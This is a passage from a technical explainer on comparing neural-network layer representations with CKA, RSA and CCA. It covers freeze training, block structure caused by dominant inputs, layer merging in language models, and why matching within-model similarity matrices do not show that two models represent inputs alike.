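Raghu and colleagues tested their interpretation with freeze training, which stops updating the lower layers while the upper ones keep training. In a convolutional network with L layers, layer k stops changing after a fraction k/L of the training time. With ten layers, the first stops after 10% of training and the fifth after half. If the layers are equally large, freeze training requires 55% of the usual weight updates. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks in the same way.

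Both networks had higher test accuracy with freeze training than without it, averaged over ten runs. The lower layers had therefore learned enough for the task by the time they were frozen, which the similarity scores alone could not show. The result doesn't show that these layers would have stopped changing by themselves. Without freezing, their later changes might have been harmless drift or overfitting to the training images. Freezing the layers in a different order would be a stricter test of whether the bottom-up order matters.

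Language models have since shown a similar order, although they differ in how completely their layers settle. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models they studied settled sooner on average because more of their later layers settled early. In the smaller models, many layers reached their final state only near the end of training. These scores compare the update each layer adds, not the running sum of updates, so a late layer couldn't score highly just because the sum included settled updates from earlier layers.

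Two layers settled in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, both only during the last third of training. At the last checkpoint before the end, similarity to the final state still decreased from layer to layer, so the order held even among layers that had not settled.

Thompson and colleagues also examined freeze training in speech networks. One network started from weights trained on Dutch and then learned English while its layers froze from the bottom up. It was more accurate than networks that used only freezing or only the Dutch starting weights. Its early layers remained more similar to the Dutch network's than to an English network's, as expected for layers that had little time to change. It differed most from both networks in the second fully connected layer, which Thompson and colleagues suggest may explain its higher accuracy. However, the ordinary English and Dutch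 networks also differed most from each other in that layer, so a large difference there is not specific to the more accurate network.

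## Blocks of similar layers

In some heatmaps, many consecutive layers form a bright square on the diagonal, which researchers call a block. Similarity usually falls as layers get further apart, but the first and last layers of a block are nearly as similar as neighbouring layers. Layers 6 to 12 of the 12-layer language model in the first section form such a block.

Researchers have explained such squares in three ways. The layers may be redundant, so that the network could do without most of them. They may form a stage of processing, in which neighbouring layers contribute to the same computation. Or a few unusual inputs may produce the high scores, regardless of how the layers represent the other inputs. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network, and each needs its own test.

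### A network with too many layers

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues took a small convolutional network that classified photographs and repeated its layers two, four or eight times.

| Depth | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% |
| 2 times | 95.0% |
| 4 times | 93.2% |
| 8 times | 91.9% |

In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To find out whether these layers still improved the representation, Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifier's accuracy rose with depth in the shallower networks but levelled off less than halfway through the deepest one.

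The classifiers are good evidence that this network's later layers are redundant, because those layers made the classes no easier to separate. But the classifiers don't show that the redundant layers caused accuracy to drop from 94.1% to 91.9%. Kaiming He and colleagues had already found that plain networks become harder to train as they get deeper, which could explain both the lower accuracy and the block of similar layers.

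The residual networks in the same study had no such square, so the square seemed to be a fault of very deep networks without residual connections. But it soon appeared in larger residual networks too.

### Large networks and small datasets

In a 2020 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks of 32 to 164 layers and shallower ones with up to ten times the usual number of channels, using ten seeds for each design. Squares appeared as the networks became deeper or wider, mostly in the last two of the three levels of image resolution. Wide networks also developed them without residual connections, so the running sum cannot be the only cause.

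Whether a square appeared depended more on the network's size relative to its training data than on its absolute size. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same designs on a fraction of the images, squares appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none when trained on the full set. Deep networks needed more layers before a square appeared when they were trained on 100 classes of photographs instead of ten.

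The squares reflected a single principal component, which can largely determine a CKA score if its variance is large enough. In the layers of a square, the first component accounted for much of the variance and varied across the inputs in nearly the same way from layer to layer. Subtracting it from every layer almost eliminated the square but changed little in networks without one.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what the layers contributed to the task. Classifiers trained on successive layers improved steadily in networks without a square of similar layers, but hardly improved inside one. They then deleted residual blocks, starting from the end of each resolution level. They kept the residual connections, so the representation passed unchanged across each gap. In networks with a square, deleting blocks from the middle level reduced accuracy only slightly, but it reduced accuracy more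 in networks without one.

The deletions are stronger evidence of redundancy than the heatmap, but they cover only part of the square. The squares mostly lay in the last two levels, while the deletions that Nguyen and colleagues report as having little effect on accuracy were in the middle one. The layers' units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. They switched between the two about as often inside the square as outside it, so each layer still applied a nonlinear transformation.

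### A few inputs behind the square

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured how far each test image lay along the first component to find which inputs it separates. In networks with a square, most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same images had these large values in layers throughout the square.

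These images, which the study calls dominant datapoints, looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one training run and white ones in another run of the same design. In networks trained on tissue scans, they shared features such as a clear pink background. Networks without a square had no such separate group.

For three runs of a 164-layer network, Nguyen and colleagues removed these images, the ones with the largest values, from the probe set and computed CKA again. Removing the top 10% eliminated the square in all three runs, and in one of them removing the top 1% was enough. Removing images did not change the network's weights, so its layers were as redundant as before.

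The dominant images have this effect because their activation vectors are much longer than those of other images and point in similar directions. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of background colour with artificial images filled entirely with the colour of an image's top left pixel. A plain blue image produced even larger activations in the "blue" network than the photographs did, but a plain white one did not. The "white" network showed the reverse.

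A constructed example shows how strong the effect can be. Two unrelated layers each have 100 units, and their activations for 1,000 inputs are normally distributed with variance 1. Each input's activation vector has a length of about 10 in each layer. Adding 100 to the first unit's activation in both layers for the same ten inputs makes the vectors for those inputs about ten times as long.

| Index | Before | After |
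|---|---|---|
| Debiased linear CKA | 0 | 0.97 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0 | 0.99 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The two layers have nothing in common except which ten inputs are unusual. Those inputs add 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance of each layer's first unit, raising it from 1 to 100, and give the two first units a covariance of 99. The other 99 units in each layer still have a variance of 1. CKA is therefore about 99²/(100² + 99), or 0.97. CCA barely changes because only one of its 100 correlations rises.

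Spearman's correlation stays low because only 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs combine an unusual input with an ordinary one, and using ranks limits how much those pairs can affect it. Comparing linear CKA with rank-based RSA is therefore a quick check for dominant inputs, but only if they are rare. With 100 unusual inputs instead of ten, Spearman's correlation would be 0.44.

Changing the kernel does not reliably fix the problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared the linear kernel with an RBF kernel and a cosine kernel, which ignores the length of the activation vectors. The linear kernel gave the strongest squares, but the dominant images affected all three. The activation vectors of these images point in similar directions, so the images remain a distinct group even when every vector has the same length. With each kernel, removing the dominant images eliminated any square that had appeared.

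The square also depends on the kind of input. In heatmaps of networks trained on ordinary photographs, the squares remained when the probe set contained distorted versions of those photographs or similar photographs of other classes. The heatmaps were substantially different when the same networks were probed with tissue scans.

During training, a square in the heatmap can keep its shape while the representations in its layers change. In one 110-layer network, the heatmap looked much the same from epoch 20 to epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). But the dominant images kept changing long after epoch 20, and in the first half of training the layers inside the square were quite different from their final state. A researcher who saw only the within-model heatmaps could conclude that the representations settled much earlier than they did.

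Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks that never developed a square. They added a penalty whenever the first component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. Average accuracy rose from 94.3% to 94.4% for a 110-layer network on ten classes, and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on 100 classes. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the square, as expected if background colour causes it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such changes to training may affect accuracy in other ways, so the small gains don't show that the square itself lowers accuracy.

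The earlier evidence of redundancy is still valid, because the classifier and layer-deletion experiments measured accuracy on the whole test set, not only on the dominant images. Large networks trained on little data seem to have both spare layers and a few inputs with very large activations, but the square comes from those inputs. Deleting layers from a network trained with the penalty would show whether the spare layers remain when the square is gone.

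### Phases in language models

Researchers often interpret blocks of similar layers in language models as stages of processing. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied four models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They computed CKA with an RBF kernel and found three groups of similar layers, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization.

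A heatmap can show where such groups begin and end, but naming them requires other evidence. Fu and colleagues approximated each layer's transformation with a linear map and counted the directions the map uses substantially. In GPT-2, this count falls from 728 to 323 between layers 2 and 3 and then rises at every layer, to 756 at layer 11. The sudden fall supports a boundary after layer 2, but the gradual rise gives little support for a second boundary between compression and specialization. Their more specific labels for GPT-2's layers, such as "Syntax Analysis" and "Semantic Core", come from earlier research, not from these measurements.

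*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) has broader support for the range of layers it selects. At each layer, it assigns every vocabulary token a direction in the model's activation space, then uses CKA to compare how different layers arrange these directions. The rows of its matrices are tokens instead of inputs, so an unusual text cannot dominate the comparison, though a few unusual tokens still could.

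The study then checks the square against four other measurements on held-out text, including how closely each layer's readout matches the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early transition is largely complete by layer 4, and the middle layers' arrangement lasts until the final layers. If several measurements change at the same layers, that is much stronger evidence of a stage than a square alone.

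A stage should also affect what the model can do, and researchers can test this by moving weights. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six base models with versions trained to reason.

1. They computed CKA between 11 recording points in every layer of each model.
2. From each matrix, they derived one coordinate per layer, which places layers with similar patterns of similarity close together.
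3. They found the run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the base model and the reasoning model.
4. They copied the weights of that run from the reasoning model into a third model of the same design, which had been through instruction training, and did not train it further.

Copying the chosen runs of layers raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 maths problems used to find the runs, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying an equally long run that did not overlap a model's chosen run lowered average accuracy, so the position of the layers mattered. Even with the chosen runs, though, two of the six models got slightly worse on one of the competition sets.

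Lee and colleagues followed layers 8 to 14 of OLMo 3 7B through its reasoning training. Similarity among these layers rose early, then fell below its starting level, even as the group became more distinct from the rest of the model. So a group of layers can contribute to a particular ability without forming a brighter square in the similarity matrix.

Stable heatmaps are weaker evidence for stages. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's CKA heatmap looks much the same on different datasets, and that substituting a layer tends to change the model's loss more if that layer has a low average CKA with the others. Both results are consistent with the pattern coming from the model rather than from a particular text. However, any feature that all texts share, such as having a first token, would also give a stable heatmap.

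### Merging layers that look alike

If the layers in a block of similar layers are redundant, a model should work without most of them. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, found such blocks in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B, while the first two layers and the last differed from the rest. They kept those three layers unchanged and merged neighbouring layers in between, as long as the model's final hidden states stayed close enough to the original ones.

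Pruning 20% of LLaMA2-7B in this way lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 66.8% to 61.9%, and pruning 35% lowered it to 51.9%. Guessing would give about 36%, so pruning 35% removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Two methods that don't rely on layer similarity did slightly better at 35% pruning, with accuracies of 52.3% and 52.4%. The middle layers were partly replaceable, but the square didn't show how many of them the model could lose.

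In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) extended the idea to layers that are far apart. They compared all pairs of layers in thirteen language models, grouped similar layers, kept one layer from each group and briefly retrained the shortened model. They report that non-adjacent pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 were 3.6 to 15.9 times as numerous as adjacent pairs that met the same threshold.

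These ratios partly reflect how many pairs of each kind exist. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which form 27 adjacent pairs and 351 non-adjacent pairs. Of these, 26 adjacent pairs (96%) and 125 non-adjacent pairs (36%) passed the threshold, so non-adjacent layers were much less likely to be similar. In SmolLM3-3B, which has the highest ratio, 93% of the non-adjacent pairs passed, so nearly the whole matrix is one square.

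The threshold may also be too low. Usama and Jung used 512 texts and give the formula for ordinary CKA, which does not correct for bias. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 units per layer. Two unrelated isotropic layers of that size would score 3,584/(512 + 3,584), or 0.875, by the formula in the section on computing the matrix. Real layers usually have a lower baseline, but a comparison with shuffled texts would show how much of each score is due to chance.

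The results of merging layers depend on the similarity measure and on which layer is kept. Usama and Jung halved the number of layers in Qwen2.5-7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| How they grouped the layers | Layer they kept from each group | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | All | 6.67 |
| CKA | The one most similar to the rest of its group | 48.92 |
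| Cosine similarity | The one most similar to the rest of its group | 35.01 |
| Cosine similarity | The one that changes its input most | 26.65 |

The scores of 48.92 and 35.01 come from one seed and one model, so they don't show that cosine similarity is better in general. Usama and Jung's rule for choosing a measure selected cosine similarity for nine of thirteen models and CKA for the other four. For those four, grouping by cosine similarity would have raised perplexity by 25.3 on average.

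The choice of which layer to keep from each group provides better evidence about redundancy. If similar layers were interchangeable, this choice would hardly matter. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer most similar to its group gave a perplexity of about 450, but keeping the layer that changed its input most gave 35. Layers in the same group therefore contributed unequally to the model's performance.

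Results from removing single layers from Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion. One of the groups contained layers 0 to 2 and 25 to 27. Skipping one of these layers raised perplexity by 312 on average, compared with about 4 for layers 7 to 17, which is still a substantial increase for a model that starts at 6.67. When the researchers passed each layer's state directly to the output step, accuracy at predicting the next token ranged from 2% to 78% within the group, so its layers were far from equivalent even though they were similar by the chosen measure.

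### Very large activations on a few tokens

Language models may have dominant tokens, just as the image networks had dominant photographs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces very large activations to a single layer, whose MLP makes the first token's state hundreds or thousands of times larger than other tokens' states. The residual stream then carries this state to later layers.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a large enough first token gives the matrix of token states one dominant singular value. This resembles the mechanism in the image networks, where one component also accounted for much of the variance. In the study's measurements, the first token usually grows at a fixed layer among the first few in each model, and the variance of the token states becomes concentrated in fewer directions at the same layer.

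Whether this produces a square in a CKA heatmap depends on what each row of the activation matrix contains. Suppose each row is one token's state, each text has 128 tokens, and the first token's state is nearly the same in every text, with 100 times the norm of the others. The first tokens are then 0.8% of the rows but account for about 99% of the variance. If the remaining variance is spread over many directions, CKA between two such layers will be above 0.99, even if the layers represent the other tokens in unrelated ways.

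The square would start where the first token's representation becomes large and end where a later layer shrinks it again. That would fit the heatmaps of Ding and colleagues, in which the first two layers and the last differ from the rest. The same heatmaps fit a middle stage of processing equally well.

If each row is an average over a text's tokens, the first token's large vector affects every row in nearly the same way. Centering removes most of this shared effect from CKA, but it remains in cosine similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in comparisons of words within a layer. Averages over all tokens had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, even random pairs, until the researchers excluded the first token. If each row holds only the last token of a longer text, the first token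 is not in the matrix.

A researcher could therefore test the explanation by computing the matrix with and without first tokens. No published study seems to have done this for CKA squares in language models. Usama and Jung's results suggest that first tokens are not the whole explanation. Their heatmaps still contain large squares even though they use averages over tokens, and centering should remove the contribution of a nearly constant first token from those averages.

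Usama and Jung also measured how unevenly variance is spread over token positions. In Mistral-7B, 5% of positions carried 68.4% of the variance, but in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B they carried only 14% to 16%. If the first token's vector had been 100 times as long as the others, that share would have been close to 100%. Either these two models had no such token in the texts used, or the measurement did not capture it.

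### Choosing between the explanations

A high CKA is compatible with all three explanations. A layer that copies its input has a CKA of 1 with the previous layer, and removing it changes nothing. A layer that reverses the sign of one unit also has a CKA of 1 with the previous layer, even if the model's answer depends on that sign. The two unrelated layers in the constructed example have a CKA of 0.97 because of ten inputs.

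| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dominant inputs from the probe set | The square disappeared in all three image networks | A few inputs produce the square |
| Training a classifier on each layer | Accuracy levelled off inside the squares of image networks | Redundancy for that task |
| Deleting or merging layers | Little loss in part of the image networks, larger losses in language models | Redundancy in some layers, but not interchangeable layers |
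| Copying a run of layers into another model | Reasoning improved on average, although similarity within the run had fallen in the model followed through training | A functional group of layers, but not a link between such groups and squares |

Removing dominant inputs is the best first test because it needs no retraining and shows whether the square holds for most of the probe set. If the square remains, deleting layers or copying their weights can show what those layers contribute.

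## Why within-model matrices do not determine similarity between models

Suppose two language models both have a bright square from layer 6 to layer 12. It is tempting to conclude that they process text in the same way, by an argument in three steps:

1. Model A has a certain within-model matrix on a probe set.
2. Model B has nearly the same matrix on the same probe set.
3. Therefore, A and B represent these inputs alike.

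Each entry in a within-model matrix compares two layers of the same model, so the matrices for models A and B contain no comparison between a layer of A and a layer of B. Two models can have the same matrix even if their representations differ, so matching matrices do not show that the models have similar representations.

A within-model matrix also leaves out most of the information about the inputs. For a model with 12 layers, the matrix has 66 scores above the diagonal. With 1,000 inputs, each layer has 499,500 distances between pairs of inputs, or nearly six million across the model. Many different sets of distances give the same 66 scores.

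This inference seems to occur in published work. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) mentions a block pattern in the hidden representations of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, and takes it to suggest that training produces "stable, repeatable alignment across models". If the blocks come from each model's own matrix, they show only that both models have blocks.

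### One shuffle for all layers

A counterexample follows from the definitions of the indexes. For any model A, we can define a model B that responds to each input as A responds to a different one. For example, B might respond to photo 1 as A responds to photo 3, and to photo 2 as A responds to photo 1. The reassignment is the same in every layer. If X is the activation matrix of one of A's layers, the matching layer of B has the activation matrix ΠX, where Π is the permutation matrix that reorders the inputs.

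Every score within B then equals the corresponding score within A.

- For RSA, B's RDMs contain the same distances as A's, in different places. Since the shuffle moves the distances of every layer in the same way, the correlation between two layers' lists stays the same.
- For CKA, the Gram matrices K and L of two layers become ΠKΠᵀ and ΠLΠᵀ. Each product KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ moves to a new position, but the sum of the products doesn't change.
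- For CCA, the whitened layers become ΠQ_X and ΠQ_Y. Their product is Q_XᵀΠᵀΠQ_Y, which equals Q_XᵀQ_Y because ΠᵀΠ = I. The canonical correlations are therefore the same, and so are the SVCCA and PWCCA scores.

When A is compared with B, the shuffle affects only one of the two layers, so it doesn't cancel. The comparison pairs A's response to photo 1 with A's response to photo 3. Gröger and colleagues shuffle rows in the same way to find what unrelated layers would score, so a random shuffle of a large probe set brings cross-model similarity down to about chance level.

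The four inputs from the section on RSA and CKA serve as a small example. They are numbered 1 to 4 here to avoid confusion with the models.

| Input | A, first layer | A, next layer | B, first layer | B, next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

In the first layer, the distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 have the ranks 1, 3, 6, 2, 5, 4 in A and 3, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5 in B. The squared differences add up to 54, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 324/210 = −0.543. For the next layer, the sum is 62 and the correlation is −0.771. The table below gives all the RSA scores.

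| | A, first | A, next | B, first | B, next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 | 0.943 | −0.543 | −0.600 |
| A, next | 0.943 | 1 | −0.714 | −0.771 |
| B, first | −0.543 | −0.714 | 1 | 0.943 |
| B, next | −0.600 | −0.771 | 0.943 | 1 |

The two within-model matrices are identical, but every cross-model score is negative. Inputs 1 and 4 are furthest apart in model A, while inputs 2 and 3 are furthest apart in model B. Other shuffles of the four inputs would give quite different cross-model scores, and the average over all 24 shuffles is exactly 0. Linear CKA shows the same contrast, with a score of 0.974 within each model and 0.006 and 0.008 between the corresponding layers.

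An ordinary network can carry out such a shuffle. Suppose the probe set contains every photograph together with its negative, in which a pixel of brightness p has brightness 1 − p. If each unit in A's first layer receives every pixel, then

w·(1 − p) + b = −w·p + (b + Σw)

Reversing the signs of A's first-layer weights and adding the sum of the old weights to each offset therefore gives a network B that treats each photograph as A treats its negative. A and B have the same architecture and, on this probe set, identical within-model matrices. Their similarity to each other depends on how similarly A treats a photograph and its negative, which A's within-model matrix doesn't show.

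How much a shuffle lowers the cross-model score depends on which inputs it exchanges. If it only exchanges photographs of the same class, two late layers that mainly separate the classes will still have a high score.

### Rotations of the example axis

For linear CKA and CCA, shuffles belong to a much larger family of counterexamples that rotate the columns of the activation matrices. Let R be an n by n rotation matrix that leaves a column of ones unchanged and so preserves every unit's mean. For each layer of A with activation matrix X, let the matching layer of B have activation matrix RX.

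Kornblith and colleagues write both indexes in terms of inner products between vectors over the inputs. For two centered layers X and Y of A, the inner products between the corresponding layers of B are

(RX)ᵀ(RY) = XᵀRᵀRY = XᵀY

All linear CKA and CCA scores within B therefore equal those within A. RSA scores generally change, because a rotation that isn't a shuffle mixes the responses to different inputs, which changes the individual distances.

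With enough inputs, the cross-model scores can be exactly 0. Suppose the centered units from all of A's recorded layers together span r dimensions. Centered vectors over n inputs lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If n − 1 is at least 2r, some rotation maps the r-dimensional subspace to one perpendicular to it. With that rotation, every unit in B is uncorrelated with every unit in A. For a model with 12 layers of 768 units, r is at most 9,216, so 18,433 inputs are enough.

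This derivation shows that such representations can exist, but not that training would produce them. In a very simple example, the probe set has four photographs and every layer of each network has one unit.

| Photograph | Every layer of A | Every layer of B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 1 | 1 |
| White cat | 1 | −1 |
| Black car | −1 | 1 |
| White car | −1 | −1 |

Network A separates cats from cars, and network B separates black objects from white ones. Every CKA and CCA score is 1 between layers of the same network and 0 between layers of different networks. B's responses match A's with the white cat and the black car exchanged, but neither network received scrambled inputs. The two networks respond to different properties of the same photographs.

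Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations must specify when two representations count as equivalent. If matching within-model matrices were the standard, a cat detector and a colour detector would count as equivalent. Yao and colleagues also point out that models of different widths have no common activation space, so they must be compared using something that both models assign to the same inputs, such as a table of similarities or each input's nearest neighbours. A within-model matrix has no rows or columns for inputs, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

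### Methods that ignore which input is which

Some methods deliberately ignore which input produced each point. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) compares layers using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This method searches for the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. For A and its shuffled copy, it would undo the shuffle and give a distance of 0.

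Gao and colleagues use the distance to look for groups of similar layers within one network. Between networks, a distance of 0 would mean the two sets of points have the same shape, even if different inputs occupy corresponding positions. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) names two other measures, Geometry Score and IMD, that don't require matching individual points.

Sometimes the shape alone is enough to determine which points match. In the four-input example with activations 0, 1, 3 and 7, all six distances are different, so only one matching preserves them. In the example with cats and cars, several matchings preserve the distances equally well.

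The same difficulty can arise in real data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a test in which one speech encoder processed two speakers reading the same sentences. In the encoder's original coordinates, the sentences could be paired perfectly. When a method tried to align the two sets without knowing any pairs, an average of 26.5% of the candidates ended up closer to a sentence than its true partner was. Even full sets of representations may therefore not be enough to find the correct pairing, and a within-model matrix contains far less information.

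### What shared inputs guarantee

Models A and B usually receive the same pixels for each photograph. If a layer in each model stays close to the pixel representation, the two layers must also be fairly close to each other, which rules out an arbitrary shuffle.

After centering and scaling to length 1, each layer's Gram matrix is a point on a sphere, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such points. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) uses this angle, arccos(CKA), as the distance between layers. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proves that angles of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two layers is at most the sum of their distances to any third layer.

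If two layers X and Y both have a CKA of c with the pixels, the angle between them is therefore at most twice arccos(c). Taking the cosine gives

CKA(X, Y) ≥ 2c² − 1

If two layers each have a CKA of c = 0.9 with the pixels, each is 25.8° from the pixels. The layers are at most 51.7° apart, so their CKA with each other is at least 0.62. The forum post *when is correlation transitive* derives the same bound for ordinary correlations. Dubrovskiy (2022) notes in *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance* that two vectors can each correlate highly with a third without correlating with each other.

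The bound leaves open how much the layers agree beyond what they share with the pixels. Subtract from each layer's normalized Gram matrix its projection onto that of the pixels, and let ρ be the cosine between the remainders. Then

CKA(X, Y) = c² + (1 − c²)ρ

The pixels account for the first term. ρ can be as low as −1, at which point the score reaches the lower bound. If the remainders are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the score is c².

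| CKA of each layer with the pixels | Lowest possible CKA between the layers | CKA if the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| 0.90 | 0.620 | 0.810 |
| 0.80 | 0.280 | 0.640 |
| 0.71 | 0.008 | 0.504 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

When c is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), the bound is negative. Linear CKA cannot be negative, so the bound then provides no information.

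The forum post proves that c² is the average score between two randomly chosen vectors that each correlate with a third at c. Gram matrices of trained layers are not random vectors, so c² is only a rough guide for them. The input correction by Cui and colleagues is close to an estimate of ρ, except that it also sets negative eigenvalues to zero. Neither model's within-model matrix contains ρ, even with an extra row for the pixels.

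The bound can be reached, as in the example of the cats and cars. Let the shared input representation have two units with equal variance, one for the type of object and one for its colour. Network A keeps only the type, and network B keeps only the colour. Each has a CKA of 0.707 with the input, but their CKA with each other is 0.

The bound is most useful for early layers, which are the fewest steps from the pixels. Later layers can be very similar to their neighbours but have little in common with the input, so a bound based on shared inputs may not constrain them at all.

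### Adding the labels as a second reference point

Lange and colleagues come closer to comparing models by adding a second shared reference, the correct class labels. They measured how far each layer was from the pixels and from the labels on 1,000 test photographs. They also treated the sequence of layers as a path on the sphere and measured the angle at each turn.

The resulting curves for residual networks of different widths and depths nearly overlapped when plotted against relative depth. Lange and colleagues conclude that all these networks follow roughly the same trajectory.

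Their curves are better evidence than matching within-model matrices, because the pixels and labels are the same for every network. However, a layer's distances from the pixels and the labels don't determine its position on a sphere with many dimensions. Even on Earth, Tehran and Tokyo are almost equally far from the North Pole but thousands of kilometres apart.

For every 0.1 radians that a residual block moved the representation towards the labels, it moved it about 0.3 radians in a perpendicular direction. Two networks can make equally large perpendicular movements in different directions, so these measurements leave considerable room for the networks to differ. The turning angles don't rule this out, since nearly all of them were close to 90° and paths with the same angles can lead to different places.

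The angle Lange and colleagues use as a distance can also compare layers from two different networks, as long as both process the same inputs. Measuring it between the networks would directly test the claim about a common trajectory.

### Layout and content

Matching within-model matrices could still be some evidence that two models are alike, because if A and B had the same representations at every layer, their matrices would match. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models with different representations also have matching matrices.

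For example, suppose that half of the pairs of models in a collection represent inputs alike, and that the matrices of these pairs always match. If the matrices also match in 80% of the other pairs, a match raises the probability that two models are alike from 50% to only 56%. If they match in 10% of the other pairs, a match raises the probability to 91%.

A within-model matrix shows the depths at which a model's representations change a lot or a little, but not which inputs each layer represents as similar. Two models can have the same pattern of change because they share an architecture, as with the bands and grids of residual networks, even if they differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

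The results of Lange and colleagues also suggest that layout depends on architecture. The residual networks' curves coincided at the same relative depth, but the curves of VGG networks, which have no residual connections, differed from these. In the VGG networks, progress towards the labels depended much more on the absolute number of layers.

A simple calculation shows how loosely layout and content can be connected. Let every layer of A contain one feature that B also has, with a share p of the variance, and one private feature with the rest. B has the same shared feature in the same proportion, plus a private feature of its own, and all three features are uncorrelated. Every entry of both within-model matrices is 1, whatever p is. The CKA between the models is

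p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

The similarity between the two models is 0.06 if the shared feature accounts for 20% of the variance, 0.50 if it accounts for half, and 0.94 if it accounts for 80%. The same pair of heatmaps is therefore compatible with anything from almost no similarity to nearly perfect similarity.

### The same distinction in brain scans

Neuroscientists have measured a similar gap in people. For *Dynamic reconfiguration of the default mode network during narrative comprehension* (2016), Simony, Honey and colleagues scanned people's brains while they rested, listened to a story, or listened to the same story with its paragraphs or words out of order. They studied the default mode network, a group of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together.

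They calculated two kinds of matrix. The first contains correlations over time between regions of the same brain, much like a within-model matrix. The second contains correlations between a region in one person and a region in other people, much like a cross-model matrix.

The within-brain correlations were largely the same in all four conditions, but the between-brain correlations changed greatly. They were statistically indistinguishable from zero at rest (between −0.1 and 0.1) and rose as the story became more coherent. A classifier identified the condition correctly 80% of the time from the between-brain patterns and 37% of the time from the within-brain patterns.

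People at rest have no common stimulus, so a given moment in one person's scan has no counterpart in another's. Comparing the scans moment by moment is therefore like comparing A with its shuffled copy, because the activity doesn't correspond even though the layout within each brain is familiar.

Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019) come closest to stating this point generally in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*. They write that ordinary within-brain analysis finds very similar networks at rest and during a story, while the correlations between people disappear at rest. They divide a brain region's activity into a response to the stimulus that people share, a response to it that is specific to one person, and activity unrelated to it. Only the shared response produces a systematic correlation between people.

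The parallel with artificial networks is incomplete, because breathing and head movements can raise the correlations within a brain, and a trained network has nothing comparable. But a network can respond to the inputs in ways that no other network shares, like the private features in the calculation above. If these responses persist from layer to layer, they raise the similarity between the network's layers without raising its similarity to other networks.

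### When layout could predict content

Researchers could test whether models with similar within-model matrices also have similar representations by examining many pairs of models. For each pair, they would measure the similarity between the two matrices and between the models' representations of the same inputs. The pairs would need to include models with the same architecture but different training tasks, as well as untrained models. Otherwise, the two measurements might correlate only because models with the same architecture score higher on both.

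A match is also more informative if the architecture doesn't explain it. A bright band in the matrices of two residual networks shows little similarity beyond what one would expect of any two residual networks. If two models of different designs both changed abruptly at the same relative depth, and their untrained versions did not, a common cause in the task or data would be more likely. The matrices still wouldn't show whether the change gave the models the same representations.

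*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) suggests that the blocks of similar layers in large networks may be related to zones where other researchers have found that representations preserve meaning across languages and across types of input, such as text and images. If this relation held for many models, researchers could use a block's position to decide where to look for similarity between models. In the image networks of Nguyen and colleagues, however, blocks of the same kind depended on blue backgrounds in one training run and white ones in another.

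Researchers can get a single similarity score for two whole networks without comparing within-model matrices. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into probabilities for a random walk between inputs. They multiply the tables of a network's layers together to get one n by n table for the whole network, then compare two networks' tables with CKA or a related measure. The rows still stand for particular inputs, so the method can detect a shuffle. On the ReSi benchmark, which covers 14 architectures and seven datasets, it gave the best results so far in several of the language and vision tests.

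### What different matrices rule out

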